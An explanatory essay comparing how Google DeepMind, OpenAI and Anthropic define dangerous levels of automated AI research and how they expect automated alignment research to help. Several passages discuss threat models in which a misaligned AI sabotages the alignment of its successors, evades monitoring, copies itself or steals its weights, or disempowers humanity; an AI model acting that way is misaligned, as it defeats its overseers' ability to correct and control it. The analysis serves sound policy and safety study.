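# Automated AI research as a danger threshold and a safety resource in developers' policies

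## Why AI companies both fear and want AI that does AI research

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do the work of AI researchers and engineers, in part or in full. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable AI models, are all working towards it and all count it among the severe risks they prepare for. Each has published a safety framework, a policy that describes which capabilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do once a model has them. These are Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Each contains a research-automation threshold, a level of AI research automation that calls for stronger safeguards, though the wording differs between companies and has changed over the years.

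In their plans, the companies treat this ability as a hazard but also expect it to help them make AI safe. An AI system that can do the work of an AI researcher can presumably also do the work of one who studies how to keep AI systems under control.

### What AI researchers do

Suppose a company wants its next model to be better at mathematics. Someone has to choose a question (would a different mix of training data help?), write the code to test it, run a training experiment on many specialised chips, and judge whether the result is real or an accident of the setup. Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026), named after a database of about 1,000 American jobs, breaks this work into more than sixty tasks in six groups: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. One group is fairly routine work, which consists of monitoring a training run and fixing problems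 as they come up.

These activities take up very different amounts of time. AI researchers interviewed by Epoch AI in 2024 gave descriptions suggesting that forming hypotheses and planning are vital but fill relatively little of a project. All of them expected engineering tasks to drive automation over the following five years. An AI system could therefore take over most of the hours in a research project while people still made nearly all the choices. OpenAI was in roughly this position in the summer of 2026. It reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its researchers were handing more of every kind of work to AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer), but that high-level planning was still a minimal share of the agents' output.

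Automation also comes in degrees, which Epoch AI rates from 0 to 5 for each task. At 2, the AI system speeds up parts of the task while a person directs the work and reviews everything. At 4, it completes most of the task from a general request, and the person supervises, corrects and approves. It works from end to end with little or no human involvement only at 5. A company that says it has "automated" part of its research could mean any of the upper levels, and the level affects who would notice a mistake.

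Much of this happens out of public view because companies use their own models for research internally, which is called internal deployment, and can do so before anyone outside has seen the model.

### Capabilities research and alignment research

Capabilities research is meant to make AI systems more able. One example is finding a way to train an equally good model with half the computing power. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the first version of the company's safety framework, uses a twofold efficiency gain of this kind to illustrate what a fully autonomous AI researcher might discover.

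Alignment research is meant to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and to check that they do. For example, researchers might deliberately train a model to misbehave and see whether their tests catch it, as OpenAI proposed in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). "Safety research" is a broader term that also covers monitoring AI systems and securing them against theft and misuse.

Some work is both safety research and capabilities research. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a model's answers, and training then pushes the model towards the kind they preferred. A model that does what its users ask is safer in one respect and also a better product. OpenAI listed the technique in 2023 among its current methods for aligning AI, while a researcher interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) cited it as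 an example of an improvement that works on large models but may not work on small ones.

Besides sharing some techniques, alignment and capabilities research both involve writing code, training models and interpreting the results. An AI system that can do this work for one has most of the skills it needs for the other, so a company would find it hard to build an automated alignment researcher that was no use for capabilities research.

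### The fear

The worry begins with AI systems taking over part of the research and speeding it up. A better model arrives sooner than it would have, and the company puts that model to work on research as well. When each generation of AI systems speeds up the development of the next, the process is called recursive self-improvement. People use the term loosely, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that some definitions would fit almost any technology. The paper instead uses "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI systems are enough to keep progress accelerating without any growth in human labour or training compute (the computing power used for training). Even full automation of AI research would not necessarily lead to self-sustaining acceleration.

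Whether automating AI research would make progress accelerate depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, express this as a number, *r*, the returns to research effort. Better AI adds to the research workforce, but each further advance takes more work to find. If *r* is below 1, the added workforce doesn't make up for the added difficulty, and progress slows. At 1 the two effects cancel out and progress continues at a steady rate. Above 1 it accelerates for as long as *r* stays there. They cite estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If *r* held at those values after full automation and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

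Both conditions are far from certain, and the paper acknowledges that the data behind the estimates are thin. Still, its authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark of Anthropic, so people at the companies concerned take the scenario seriously. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters were more skeptical. They estimated the chance that AI would soon lead to as much progress in two years as there was in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among generalist forecasters with strong records. They gave those answers before the companies reported their large increases in automation during 2026.

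Faster AI progress is dangerous mainly because protective measures still take calendar time. If AI advanced at ten times today's pace, a law that took two years to pass would come into force after twenty years' worth of progress at the current rate. Security has the same problem on a smaller scale, and OpenAI (2023) noted that measures such as hardening security need adequate lead time. AI could also speed up some of the protective work. Chan and colleagues think that attack and defence might keep pace with each other in computer security, where nearly everything is digital. They are less hopeful about biology. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to people one at a time.

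Human oversight may also suffer because people who do less of the research have fewer chances to notice that something is wrong, and in time may lose the expertise to recognise it. Chan and colleagues add that a misaligned system, one with aims its developers did not intend, could sabotage the development of its successors. These problems would arise just as the systems became most powerful. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, told the news site Transformer, in *When AI starts writing itself*, that this is the period "where it's most important to go slowly and cautiously".

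### The hope

The hopeful version uses the same labour for automated alignment research, meaning alignment research in which AI systems do most of the work. A company builds an AI system about as good at alignment research as a capable person. It runs a great many copies, each working faster than a human could, to find out how to make the next model safe. The company uses what they find to train that model, which then works on making the model after it safe.

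Automated research could greatly increase the labour available for safety work. Forethought asked its interviewees to imagine a company where 30 digital copies replace each employee and every copy thinks 30 times as fast, which makes 900 times the mental labour. A team of 25 alignment researchers would then have the labour of 22,500. If even a small part of that labour turned into results, so that safety research moved ten times as fast, five years of research would take six months. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher".

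Automating alignment research is awkward because the first automated researcher has to be reliable enough to work on alignment before anyone has solved it. The plan needs that system to be only good enough to help with the next step, and much of the disagreement is over whether such a starting point exists.

### Why ten times the labour is not ten times the progress

Both the fear and the hope depend on how much faster research would go, and two quantities are easy to confuse here. Productivity uplift is how much more work researchers get done with AI than without it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* sets out one reading of a fourfold uplift, in which the company gains as much as if its technical staff worked four hours for every hour they work now. The pace of progress is how fast AI capabilities improve per calendar year, and it usually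 rises by less than productivity does.

Suppose a research project takes ten months, of which researchers spend six waiting for training runs to finish and four working. If AI makes the human work four times as fast, that work takes one month and the project takes seven, a speed-up of about 1.4 times. If AI does the human work instantly, the six months of waiting remain, so the speed-up is about 1.7 times, and more AI labour cannot increase it.

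This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists first used to work out how much a program gains from running on many processors. As *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) gives it, if a share *p* of the work can be sped up *N* times, the whole goes faster by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*)

and however large *N* becomes, the result stays below 1/(1 − *p*). In the example *p* is 0.4. Output figures can mislead for a related reason: in one case that METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, modelled, researchers produced eight times as much code but had a productivity uplift of only 2.75.

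The 60% figure is invented, though, and the real share could change. If AI researchers also found ways to halve the waiting, the project would take three months, a speed-up of 3.3. The people Forethought interviewed suggested several ways of doing this, such as stopping hopeless experiments early, testing ideas at a smaller scale, and avoiding subtle mistakes that make a finished experiment worthless. They disagreed about how much these would help in total. Most of them still saw the running time of experiments as the main constraint, and they guessed that 900 times the labour might make AI progress 2 to 20 times as fast. Only five people were interviewed, in March 2024, and they stressed how unsure they were. But even a doubling of speed would halve the time available for everything that has to happen alongside AI progress.

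Waiting for experiments also limits how much automation can deliver the speedup in alignment research that companies hope for. If alignment researchers spend a larger share of their time waiting than capabilities researchers do, automation will help them less.

### 2023: the goal and the warning

Within six months, OpenAI committed itself to treating automated AI research as both a danger and a safety resource. On 5 July 2023 it announced the Superalignment team, led by its cofounder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI explained that its existing methods depended on people supervising AI, and that people would not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves. The team therefore planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing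 power it had secured by then, and gave it four years to solve the core technical problems.

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework on 18 December. The framework sorted risks into four levels and put a model that could "conduct AI research fully autonomously" at the highest, Critical. OpenAI's stated reason was that such a model could set off an intelligence explosion, meaning runaway self-improvement whose gains might come too fast for people to anticipate or react to.

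The two documents describe systems that are hard to tell apart. The framework barred further development of a model at the Critical level until safeguards had reduced the risk, but OpenAI added that this "should not preclude safety-enhancing development". That exception works only if the company can separate safety work from capabilities work, and building an automated alignment researcher is both.

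OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, as both its leaders left. Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it had never received anything close to the promised amount. OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment. In April 2025, the company replaced its Preparedness Framework with a version that made AI self-improvement a separate category with two levels, High and Critical. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI called the capabilities it tracks "dual-use" and said it expected great benefits from them.

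In September 2026 OpenAI said it was still aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, partly because one could help solve alignment. In the same post, it conceded that it could not assume safety would keep pace. In an essay published alongside the post, Pachocki called the need to build defensive systems the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly. Kahn (2026) called that argument circular in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

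A company can consistently regard automated AI research as dangerous and still use it for protection, but only under four conditions. The company has to notice when its models reach the danger threshold (detection), and then apply its safeguards or slow down, even with competitors close behind (restraint). Safety research has to gain enough from automation to keep pace with capabilities research (benefit). And people have to be able to rely on the safety results that AI systems produce (trust), especially when those results go into a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The companies' position depends on all four premises. For example, a company that meets the first three but wrongly trusts its automated researchers will go ahead more confidently than before, even though it has less reason to be confident.

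## How the three companies define the dangerous level

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a definition of the dangerous level of AI research automation and since revised it. Some of the definitions describe an ability of the model, such as replacing a team of researchers, while others describe an effect of using it, such as faster AI progress. A company can test for an ability before it puts the model to work. It can observe an effect only afterwards, but the evidence then comes from real research.

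### Google DeepMind: acceleration and automation

Google DeepMind works under version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 April 2026. The framework's main thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, are levels at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added protections. Two of them concern machine learning research and development (ML R&D).

A model reaches "ML R&D acceleration level 1" once people have put it to work on developing AI and, as a result, progress has become "substantially" faster than "historical rates". It reaches "ML R&D automation level 1" when it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that is "focused on improving AI capabilities", at "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs".

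Google defines the acceleration level by an effect but gives no figure for "substantially" and no years for "historical rates". Because the definition says "has been used", an unused model could not reach the level, however good a researcher it was, even if an identical copy that Google had put to work could.

Google's automation level requires an ability and sets a condition on its cost. A system that could replace a team only at fifty times the price of the people would not qualify, presumably because nobody could afford to run enough of it to speed anything up. The word "any" is ambiguous. Google may mean that replacing a single team is enough, or that the model must be able to replace whichever team one picks. Under the second reading, models would reach the threshold later, because they would have to be able to replace even the team that is hardest to replace.

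Google is concerned that these abilities could "reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks", because they would make both misuse and misalignment more dangerous. It does not suggest that a model with these abilities would hurt anyone directly, as a model that helped someone build a weapon might.

Version 3.1 replaced version 3.0 of September 2025, which followed versions of May 2024 and February 2025. Google's list of changes for 3.1 includes no rewording of either level, but it does include the merger of the misalignment category with the one for ML R&D. The lowest level of the merged category, a "tracked" level, is for models that might be aware enough of their situation, and stealthy enough, to undermine human control. A Google model can reach this level without being good at AI research.

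### OpenAI: High and Critical

OpenAI's definitions are a year older. They come from version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, which has a category called AI Self-improvement with two levels.

A model reaches OpenAI's High level when its impact equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. OpenAI expected to need large investments in safety research, operations and security by the time a model reached Critical, and it wanted to have made significant progress on them by High.

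A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level when it is capable of "recursively self improving", which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research and development. OpenAI accepts either of two signs. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is that the model causes "a generational model improvement" in "1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", and that this continues "sustainably for several months". OpenAI gives the example of a step like that from its o1 model to o3 taking four weeks, so it was evidently counting about twenty weeks for a generation in 2024.

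These definitions replaced part of the Model Autonomy category in OpenAI's December 2023 framework. High then meant that a model could "execute open-ended, novel ML tasks on a production ML codebase", if the work was a significant step towards self-improvement. A model reached Critical if it could do fully autonomous AI research, survive and copy itself outside the company's control, or steal its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). In 2025 OpenAI moved long-range autonomy and self-replication to a list of risks that needed more study. It explained that self-improvement posed a distinct danger, a rapid acceleration in capabilities that would be hard to track.

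The revision also seems to have raised the threshold. A model that did AI research entirely on its own but no better than an ordinary researcher would have met the 2023 definition. Under the 2025 definition, a model reaches Critical only if it is superhuman or if progress becomes five times as fast.

OpenAI has said that it will change the framework again. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting it after Astra, an unreleased model, neared the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI explained that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds first outlined in a document that dated largely from 2023.

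The new version does not seem to have appeared by late November 2026. OpenAI was still applying the existing framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which explains how the company contains and monitors its models from training to release. The April 2025 definitions are therefore the newest OpenAI has published for self-improvement.

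OpenAI wrote another policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It lists self-improvement among the ways people could lose control of a model. The three risk tiers for loss of control describe how skilled a model is and how well it can evade monitoring, and none includes a speed-up in AI development. OpenAI says it will keep using the Preparedness Framework to define its own approach to the most serious risks.

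### Anthropic: two years of progress in one

Anthropic's test is whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". The phrase appeared in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) reports in its public log of changes to the policy that readers found the wording unclear, because it could have meant doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, of 2 April, Anthropic changed the wording to "progress in aggregate AI capabilities".

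Anthropic called this a clarification that did not significantly change the policy's substance, but the two readings differ greatly. In the earlier example of a ten-month project with six months of waiting, no amount of AI labour could double the speed of the work. If all of a company's research were like that, its researchers could become four or even forty times as productive and the company would still fall short of Anthropic's threshold unless AI also cut the waiting.

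Anthropic issued version 3.2 on 29 April and version 3.3 on 26 May. In its summaries of the two versions, it mentions no change to this threshold apart from unspecified "minor terminology changes" in 3.3.

Before the rewrite, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set two levels. A model reached AI R&D-4 if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic", and AI R&D-5 if it could "cause dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling is roughly the growth in training compute, with better algorithms counted as extra compute. Anthropic also named an earlier warning sign, the ability to carry out a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. It would treat a model that could not yet do this as below both levels.

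AI R&D-4 described the job of a junior researcher. One could imagine testing for it by giving a model everything such a researcher does in a month and checking the results. A model might pass and barely affect the pace of progress, if that pace depended mostly on senior people's judgement and on how long experiments take to run. The current test is closer to AI R&D-5, but it measures aggregate capabilities, which are an output of AI development, rather than effective scaling, which is an input.

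### The definitions side by side

| Threshold | Ability or effect | Size of speed-up | Baseline | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: acceleration level 1 | Effect: progress has already accelerated | "Substantially", with no figure | "Historical rates", with no years | Google, consulting outside experts as needed |
| Google: automation level 1 | Ability: replaces a capabilities team at similar cost | None given | The work and cost of Google's own teams | Google, as above |
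| OpenAI: High | Effect on researchers: like an extra engineer for each | None given | 2024 | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee |
| OpenAI: Critical, leading indicator | Ability: a superhuman research scientist | None given | Human research scientists | OpenAI, as above |
| OpenAI: Critical, lagging indicator | Effect: new generations arrive faster | Five times, for several months | 2024 | OpenAI, as above |
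| Anthropic: version 3.1 | Effect, though Anthropic calls it a capability threshold | Two times | 2018 to 2024 | Anthropic, whose Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside review of its risk reports |

The definitions rely more on observed effects than one might expect in policies meant to give warning. With most dangerous abilities, a company has to allow for outsiders who will work harder than its own testers to draw them out of a model. Google does not expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so it considers what its own researchers achieve with a model good evidence of what the model can do. That is a reasonable argument for a company at the front of the field, but it means the company learns that progress has accelerated only after the acceleration has begun.

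The baseline matters as much as the multiple. If AI advanced faster in 2024 than it did on average between 2018 and 2024, then Anthropic's baseline is lower than OpenAI's, and the gap between Anthropic's "two times" and OpenAI's "five times" is wider than it looks. Fixing the baseline years also makes gradual acceleration easier to detect. A company that compared each year only with the year before could reach ten times its original pace in small steps without ever seeing a large jump. Google's "historical rates" could allow this, because they come to include recent years in which progress had already accelerated.

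All the thresholds that depend on the pace of progress also require AI to have caused the speed-up. Buying more chips or hiring more people can speed up progress too, so a company needs to estimate how fast it would have progressed without its models.

Each company makes the judgement itself. In November 2026 OpenAI began letting four outside groups examine its work from the inside. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the groups are to evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

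### Whether alignment research counts

Google's automation level covers only the automation of teams "focused on improving AI capabilities". A model that could do all the work of Google DeepMind's alignment researchers but could not replace a capabilities team would stay below the threshold.

Google does not explain the restriction, but it fits the danger the company describes, which is that someone with unrestricted access to such a model and enough computing power could quickly build far more powerful AI. A model that was good only at alignment research would not let them do this.

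OpenAI does not separate safety research from capabilities research in most of its definitions. High refers to "every OpenAI researcher", which includes safety researchers, and a superhuman research scientist could work on either. But its lagging indicator measures new generations of models, so an alignment breakthrough would not affect it unless the breakthrough also made models more capable. The same is true of Anthropic's test, which has been explicitly about capabilities since version 3.1. The older AI R&D-4 did not distinguish safety from capabilities work, because an entry-level researcher at Anthropic might have been doing either.

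A threshold based on the pace of progress therefore excludes alignment research automatically, while one based on ability excludes it only if the company says so, and only Google DeepMind has. Its policy would let the company hand all of its alignment research to AI and remain below its automation level. The exemption is probably narrow in practice, because alignment and capabilities research require such similar skills that a general model able to replace every alignment team would be close to replacing a capabilities team too.

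Thresholds based on effects create a larger gap. Suppose a company has a model that could double the pace of AI progress but uses it only for alignment work. Capabilities advance no faster than before, so the model does not reach Google's acceleration level. That seems right as far as the speed of progress goes, but anyone who stole the model could set it to work on capabilities the same day, and the risk of such theft is Google's main reason for recommending tighter security at both levels.

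### One company under all three policies

A hypothetical company, Tallis, shows how far apart the thresholds are. Suppose its pace of progress in 2024 equaled its average for 2018 to 2024, so that all the thresholds share one baseline. In January its AI systems double that pace, and it stays doubled all year. The following January the pace rises to five times the baseline and stays there for six months.

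Tallis has very probably passed OpenAI's High threshold by the first January. High is set at the gain researchers would get from an extra engineer each. Tallis's pace has doubled, and since pace usually rises by less than productivity, this suggests that its researchers are getting more than twice as much done, which an extra engineer each would be unlikely to achieve.

Tallis reaches Google's acceleration level early in the first year, as soon as it accepts that the change is real. Tallis could argue that a doubling is not "substantial", which Google's wording doesn't rule out, but few people would agree.

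When Tallis reaches Anthropic's threshold depends on how one reads "compress". If the threshold is about what AI could do, Tallis reaches it once confident that the doubled pace would last a year. If two years of progress must actually have happened within one year, Tallis reaches it at the end of December.

In the first year, Tallis makes progress that would have taken 24 months at the old pace, but none of it counts toward OpenAI's lagging indicator for Critical, because the fivefold pace starts only in the second January. Tallis then reaches Critical at the end of March if "several months" means three, or at the end of June if it means six. Those six months produce 30 months of progress at the old pace, or between six and seven twenty-week generations. By the end of June, Tallis has made 54 months of progress in 18 months.

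The timeline does not show when Tallis reaches Google's automation level or OpenAI's leading indicator, because neither depends on pace. Tallis might have become five times as fast by running a huge number of AI workers, each about as good as a competent researcher, with a few people still directing every team. It would then have neither a superhuman scientist nor a fully automated team.

If Tallis instead levels off at four times the old pace and stays there for two years, it makes eight years' worth of progress without ever triggering the lagging indicator.

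### Objections to the definitions

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, published in May 2026, is the most detailed criticism of any of these definitions. It argues that both indicators of the Critical level come too late. The leading indicator applies only once a model is better at AI research than the best people, which leaves no time to act on it. For the lagging indicator, the critique takes "several months" to mean six and puts the progress made in that time at roughly three years, generously rounding up Tallis's 30 months. It also makes the favourable assumption that the pace stops rising at five times, though its author expects it to reach ten or twenty times soon afterwards.

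OpenAI's best defence is that Critical is its upper level and High exists to give warning. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 commentary that is harsh about much else in the policy, accepts this and says that High for self-improvement is "not too high", since models below it "aren't scary in this category". Google similarly sets alert thresholds slightly ahead of its critical levels. OpenAI would therefore get an early warning, but the next one could come much later. Its policy has no marker between High and Critical, and Tallis passed High before it made any of its 54 months of progress.

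The critique also points out that Anthropic chose a multiple of two where OpenAI chose five. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because the consequences differ. At Critical, OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. A false alarm would therefore stop development unnecessarily, which is a reason to set the level higher than one would for a milder response. That reason is weaker because each month of delay at the fivefold pace allows five months' worth of progress.

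Another objection is that "generation" is not clearly defined. OpenAI gives one example, o1 to o3, but no way to decide whether a later pair of models is an equal step. The critique adds that even the best-measured trends are uncertain. Epoch AI's estimate of how long pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, takes to become twice as efficient has a plausible range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Much of the recent improvement has come from post-training, the later stages that teach a model to reason and use tools, which researchers measure less precisely. The critique concludes that a fivefold acceleration might already lie within the measurement error.

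The top of the range is about three times the bottom, so a true fivefold change, from eight months, near the middle of the range, to under two, would fall well outside it. But a few months of data may not be enough to show the change clearly. Google and Anthropic face similar difficulties to OpenAI. Google doesn't put a number on "substantially", and Anthropic needs a measure of "aggregate AI capabilities" before it can say what two years of progress amounts to.

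The best argument for leaving the unit vague is that any single measure may stop working as models change, and that people who look at all the evidence can judge better than a formula. But OpenAI requires the risks in its tracked categories to be "measurable", meaning that the company can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for harm. If only an overall judgement can show that a model has reached Critical, the definition is hard to reconcile with that requirement.

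"Several months" is also undefined, and waiting six months rather than three would allow a further 15 months of progress at the old pace. Some waiting period makes sense, because two fast releases in a row might only mean that separate projects happened to finish together. OpenAI could also argue that it does not have to wait for proof. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company reports that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. If it did the same here, it would act after the first month or two of unusual speed, but the definition does not require it to. OpenAI could easily specify the number of months.

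The critique proposes replacing the whole definition with the 50% time horizon from METR's tests. This is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. OpenAI would halt when the horizon passed two months, which is about how long a good researcher needs to write a paper that a leading AI conference will accept. An independent body would measure the horizon. Since the horizon was doubling every three and a half months, the author hoped that this left about two years to prepare. The author admits that two months is somewhat arbitrary.

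A threshold of this kind has a unit, and an outsider could check it. It also describes an ability, so a company could test a model against it before putting the model to work. But assembling many tasks that each take skilled people two months, and confirming how long they take, would be slow and costly. The time horizon also measures the length of task a model can manage, not the pace of progress. A company held up by slow experiments could cross the two-month line with its pace barely changed, while one that ran thousands of copies of a less able model might speed up a great deal and stay below it.

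## What the companies expect from automated research, and how they justify pursuing it

The companies define the danger of automated research in their safety frameworks but mostly describe its benefits elsewhere. OpenAI made its case in two posts on 6 September 2026, and Google DeepMind's researchers made theirs in an April 2025 paper. Anthropic has explained its position in a public list of safety goals and several statements on AI that builds AI.

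### OpenAI: one system for both kinds of research

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set goals of an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by 2028, according to *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025). OpenAI now says that, by its own measurements, it has met the intern-level goal. It wants the full researcher to work under human supervision on both deep learning and alignment.

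OpenAI claims that such a system "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher", which is plausible because the two kinds of research have much in common. But OpenAI did not say how much of the system's time would go to safety, whereas in 2023 it had at least promised alignment a fixed share of its computing power.

Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, doubts that human researchers can solve alignment on their own before AI research is automated. He sees generalisation as the central difficulty. Developers need to know whether a model that learned to behave well in training will still behave well in situations unlike any in its training. Nobody has a satisfactory theory of this, and he thinks it unlikely that anyone will develop one soon "without the help of more powerful AI". He adds that alignment research has advanced together with AI in general. For example, researchers can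 monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers, which became possible only because companies had built models that reason this way.

If he is right, a company that stopped improving its models would slow its alignment research too. This is a reason to build stronger models, but it leaves open how fast to build them. Human researchers could keep improving models at the present pace while alignment researchers studied each one as it came out. To justify automating capabilities research as well, OpenAI needs a reason to hurry, and the reason Pachocki gives is that other people are building AI systems.

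OpenAI is unusually open in saying that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement). The benefits of automated research, it wrote, "do not mean that rapid RSI is necessarily an outcome we should pursue", and the decision should depend on whether people can keep control and on informed democratic choices. Yet *Hello World*, the first post on the blog of OpenAI's alignment researchers, describes their work as finding out how to safely develop and deploy increasingly capable AI, "in particular AI capable of recursive self-improvement". That wording treats building such AI as the goal and leaves open only how to do it safely.

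### Google DeepMind: safety research that keeps pace

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plan in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a system that matches or beats 99% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. They think it plausible that someone will build one by 2030, and they worry that recursive self-improvement could outpace safety research.

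Their remedy is to "apply AI to the safety and security research process, accelerating it to keep pace" with capabilities. In the near term, they expect AI to take over individual tasks such as implementing experiments, creating datasets and building the models that score other models' answers during training.

Shah and colleagues distinguish their approach from OpenAI's. They agree that companies should automate alignment research when they can, but see automation as "a way to accelerate alignment research, rather than as the primary aim". Most of their paper is about defences that people could apply to models at short notice, such as monitoring, access controls and better ways of judging a model's answers. If AI turned out to be bad at alignment research, Google DeepMind would still have these defences. OpenAI's 2023 plan was to build an automated researcher and let it do most of the work,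 so the same failure would have been a much bigger setback for OpenAI.

The paper does eventually depend on automated researchers. Its authors expect that if anyone ever builds superintelligence, AI systems may by then have made human researchers obsolete, so aligned systems would have to align their successors. They call this bootstrapping. Google DeepMind has two lines of defence against a misaligned model: training it to have the right aims, and containing it so that it cannot do severe harm even if its aims are wrong. Bootstrapping is possible only if the training succeeds. A well-contained model with the wrong aims might do no serious damage, but it would have no particular reason to "try its best" at aligning the next model, and people would find it hard to check its novel research for sabotage.

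### Anthropic: being ready by early 2027

Anthropic publishes its goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it last revised on 19 October 2026. The company considers it plausible that "as soon as early 2027" its systems could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. Its examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself.

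Most of the goals concern protections that Anthropic wants in place by then. The goal most relevant to automated research is what the company calls an "eyes on everything" state, with a target date of 1 January 2027. In that state, Anthropic would keep central records of all its critical AI development and "use AI to analyze these records for issues including concerning behavior by insiders". Insiders here include AI models as well as employees.

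Anthropic says it has already automated one piece of safety work. It had been paying outsiders to find ways past the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons. It then built an AI system to do the same job, and tested it on eight of the questions it had set the outsiders, against three generations of filter. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took one to two days, while the people had taken weeks or months. Anthropic designed the comparison and judged the results itself. The task also suits automation because an attack on a filter either works or fails, and few questions in alignment research have such a clear answer.

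In the roadmap, AI systems mainly guard and inspect. Anthropic doesn't list an automated alignment researcher among its goals, although it is automating AI development in general. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company reported that it was delegating a growing share of that development to AI, which was speeding up its work. It described recursive self-improvement as "not inevitable" but possibly closer than most institutions are prepared for. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) attributes the argument to Jack Clark, who envisages each version of Claude building the next "without human involvement".

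Google DeepMind's researchers hope to keep pace with AI development by speeding up safety research. Anthropic is not confident that alignment research would keep up. Scientific American quoted the company's view that the world should also have the option to slow or pause frontier AI development, to let "societal structures and alignment research" catch up.

One of the protections has become less definite. Until October, Anthropic had a goal with a target date to audit the alignment of its models, including internal ones that it was "deploying for large-scale, fully autonomous research" if they were much more capable than their predecessors. It usually meant to allow temporary use before an audit was complete, according to *Previous goals*, its archive of former targets. Anthropic retired the goal while it reconsidered which alignment goals are most effective. It reported that it routinely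 assesses its models' alignment, but that it had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it intended. Anthropic still expects to be doing systematic alignment audits by the time AI automates research.

### A range in which AI could help without escaping

All three companies want help from AI systems that can do serious research, but systems that capable might also be able to escape human control. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this problem in *AI for AI safety* (2025). He writes only for himself, but he disclosed in a later essay in the same series, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, that he works at Anthropic.

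Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. The capability loop is recursive self-improvement. In the safety loop, AI that people can already use safely helps them handle stronger AI, and the process repeats. This help includes alignment research, but AI could also help people evaluate risks and enforce limits on development. The safety loop has to either outpace the capability loop or restrain it.

Carlsmith calls the most favourable stage for this the "AI for AI safety sweet spot". It has two conditions:

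- AI systems are capable enough to radically improve safety, if people can get them to apply their abilities to it.
- The systems have no option of disempowering humanity, given the countermeasures that people have taken.

The second condition doesn't require the systems to have good aims, because even a system that wanted to take over would be unable to. Carlsmith calls the zone beyond this range the "spicy zone", where AI systems could disempower humanity and people are relying on them to choose not to.

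Suppose capability could be measured on a single scale, where AI becomes very useful for safety at 60 points and could escape control at 80, or at 90 with good countermeasures. If capability rises by ten points a year, the countermeasures lengthen the window from two years to three. But if automated research makes progress five times as fast, the same thirty points take about seven months. Carlsmith therefore sees the window as a promising time to slow down, because AI labour would be available to make use of the extra time. He also raises the obvious objection that people who race towards the danger point while promising to stop at the last moment invite scepticism about whether they will.

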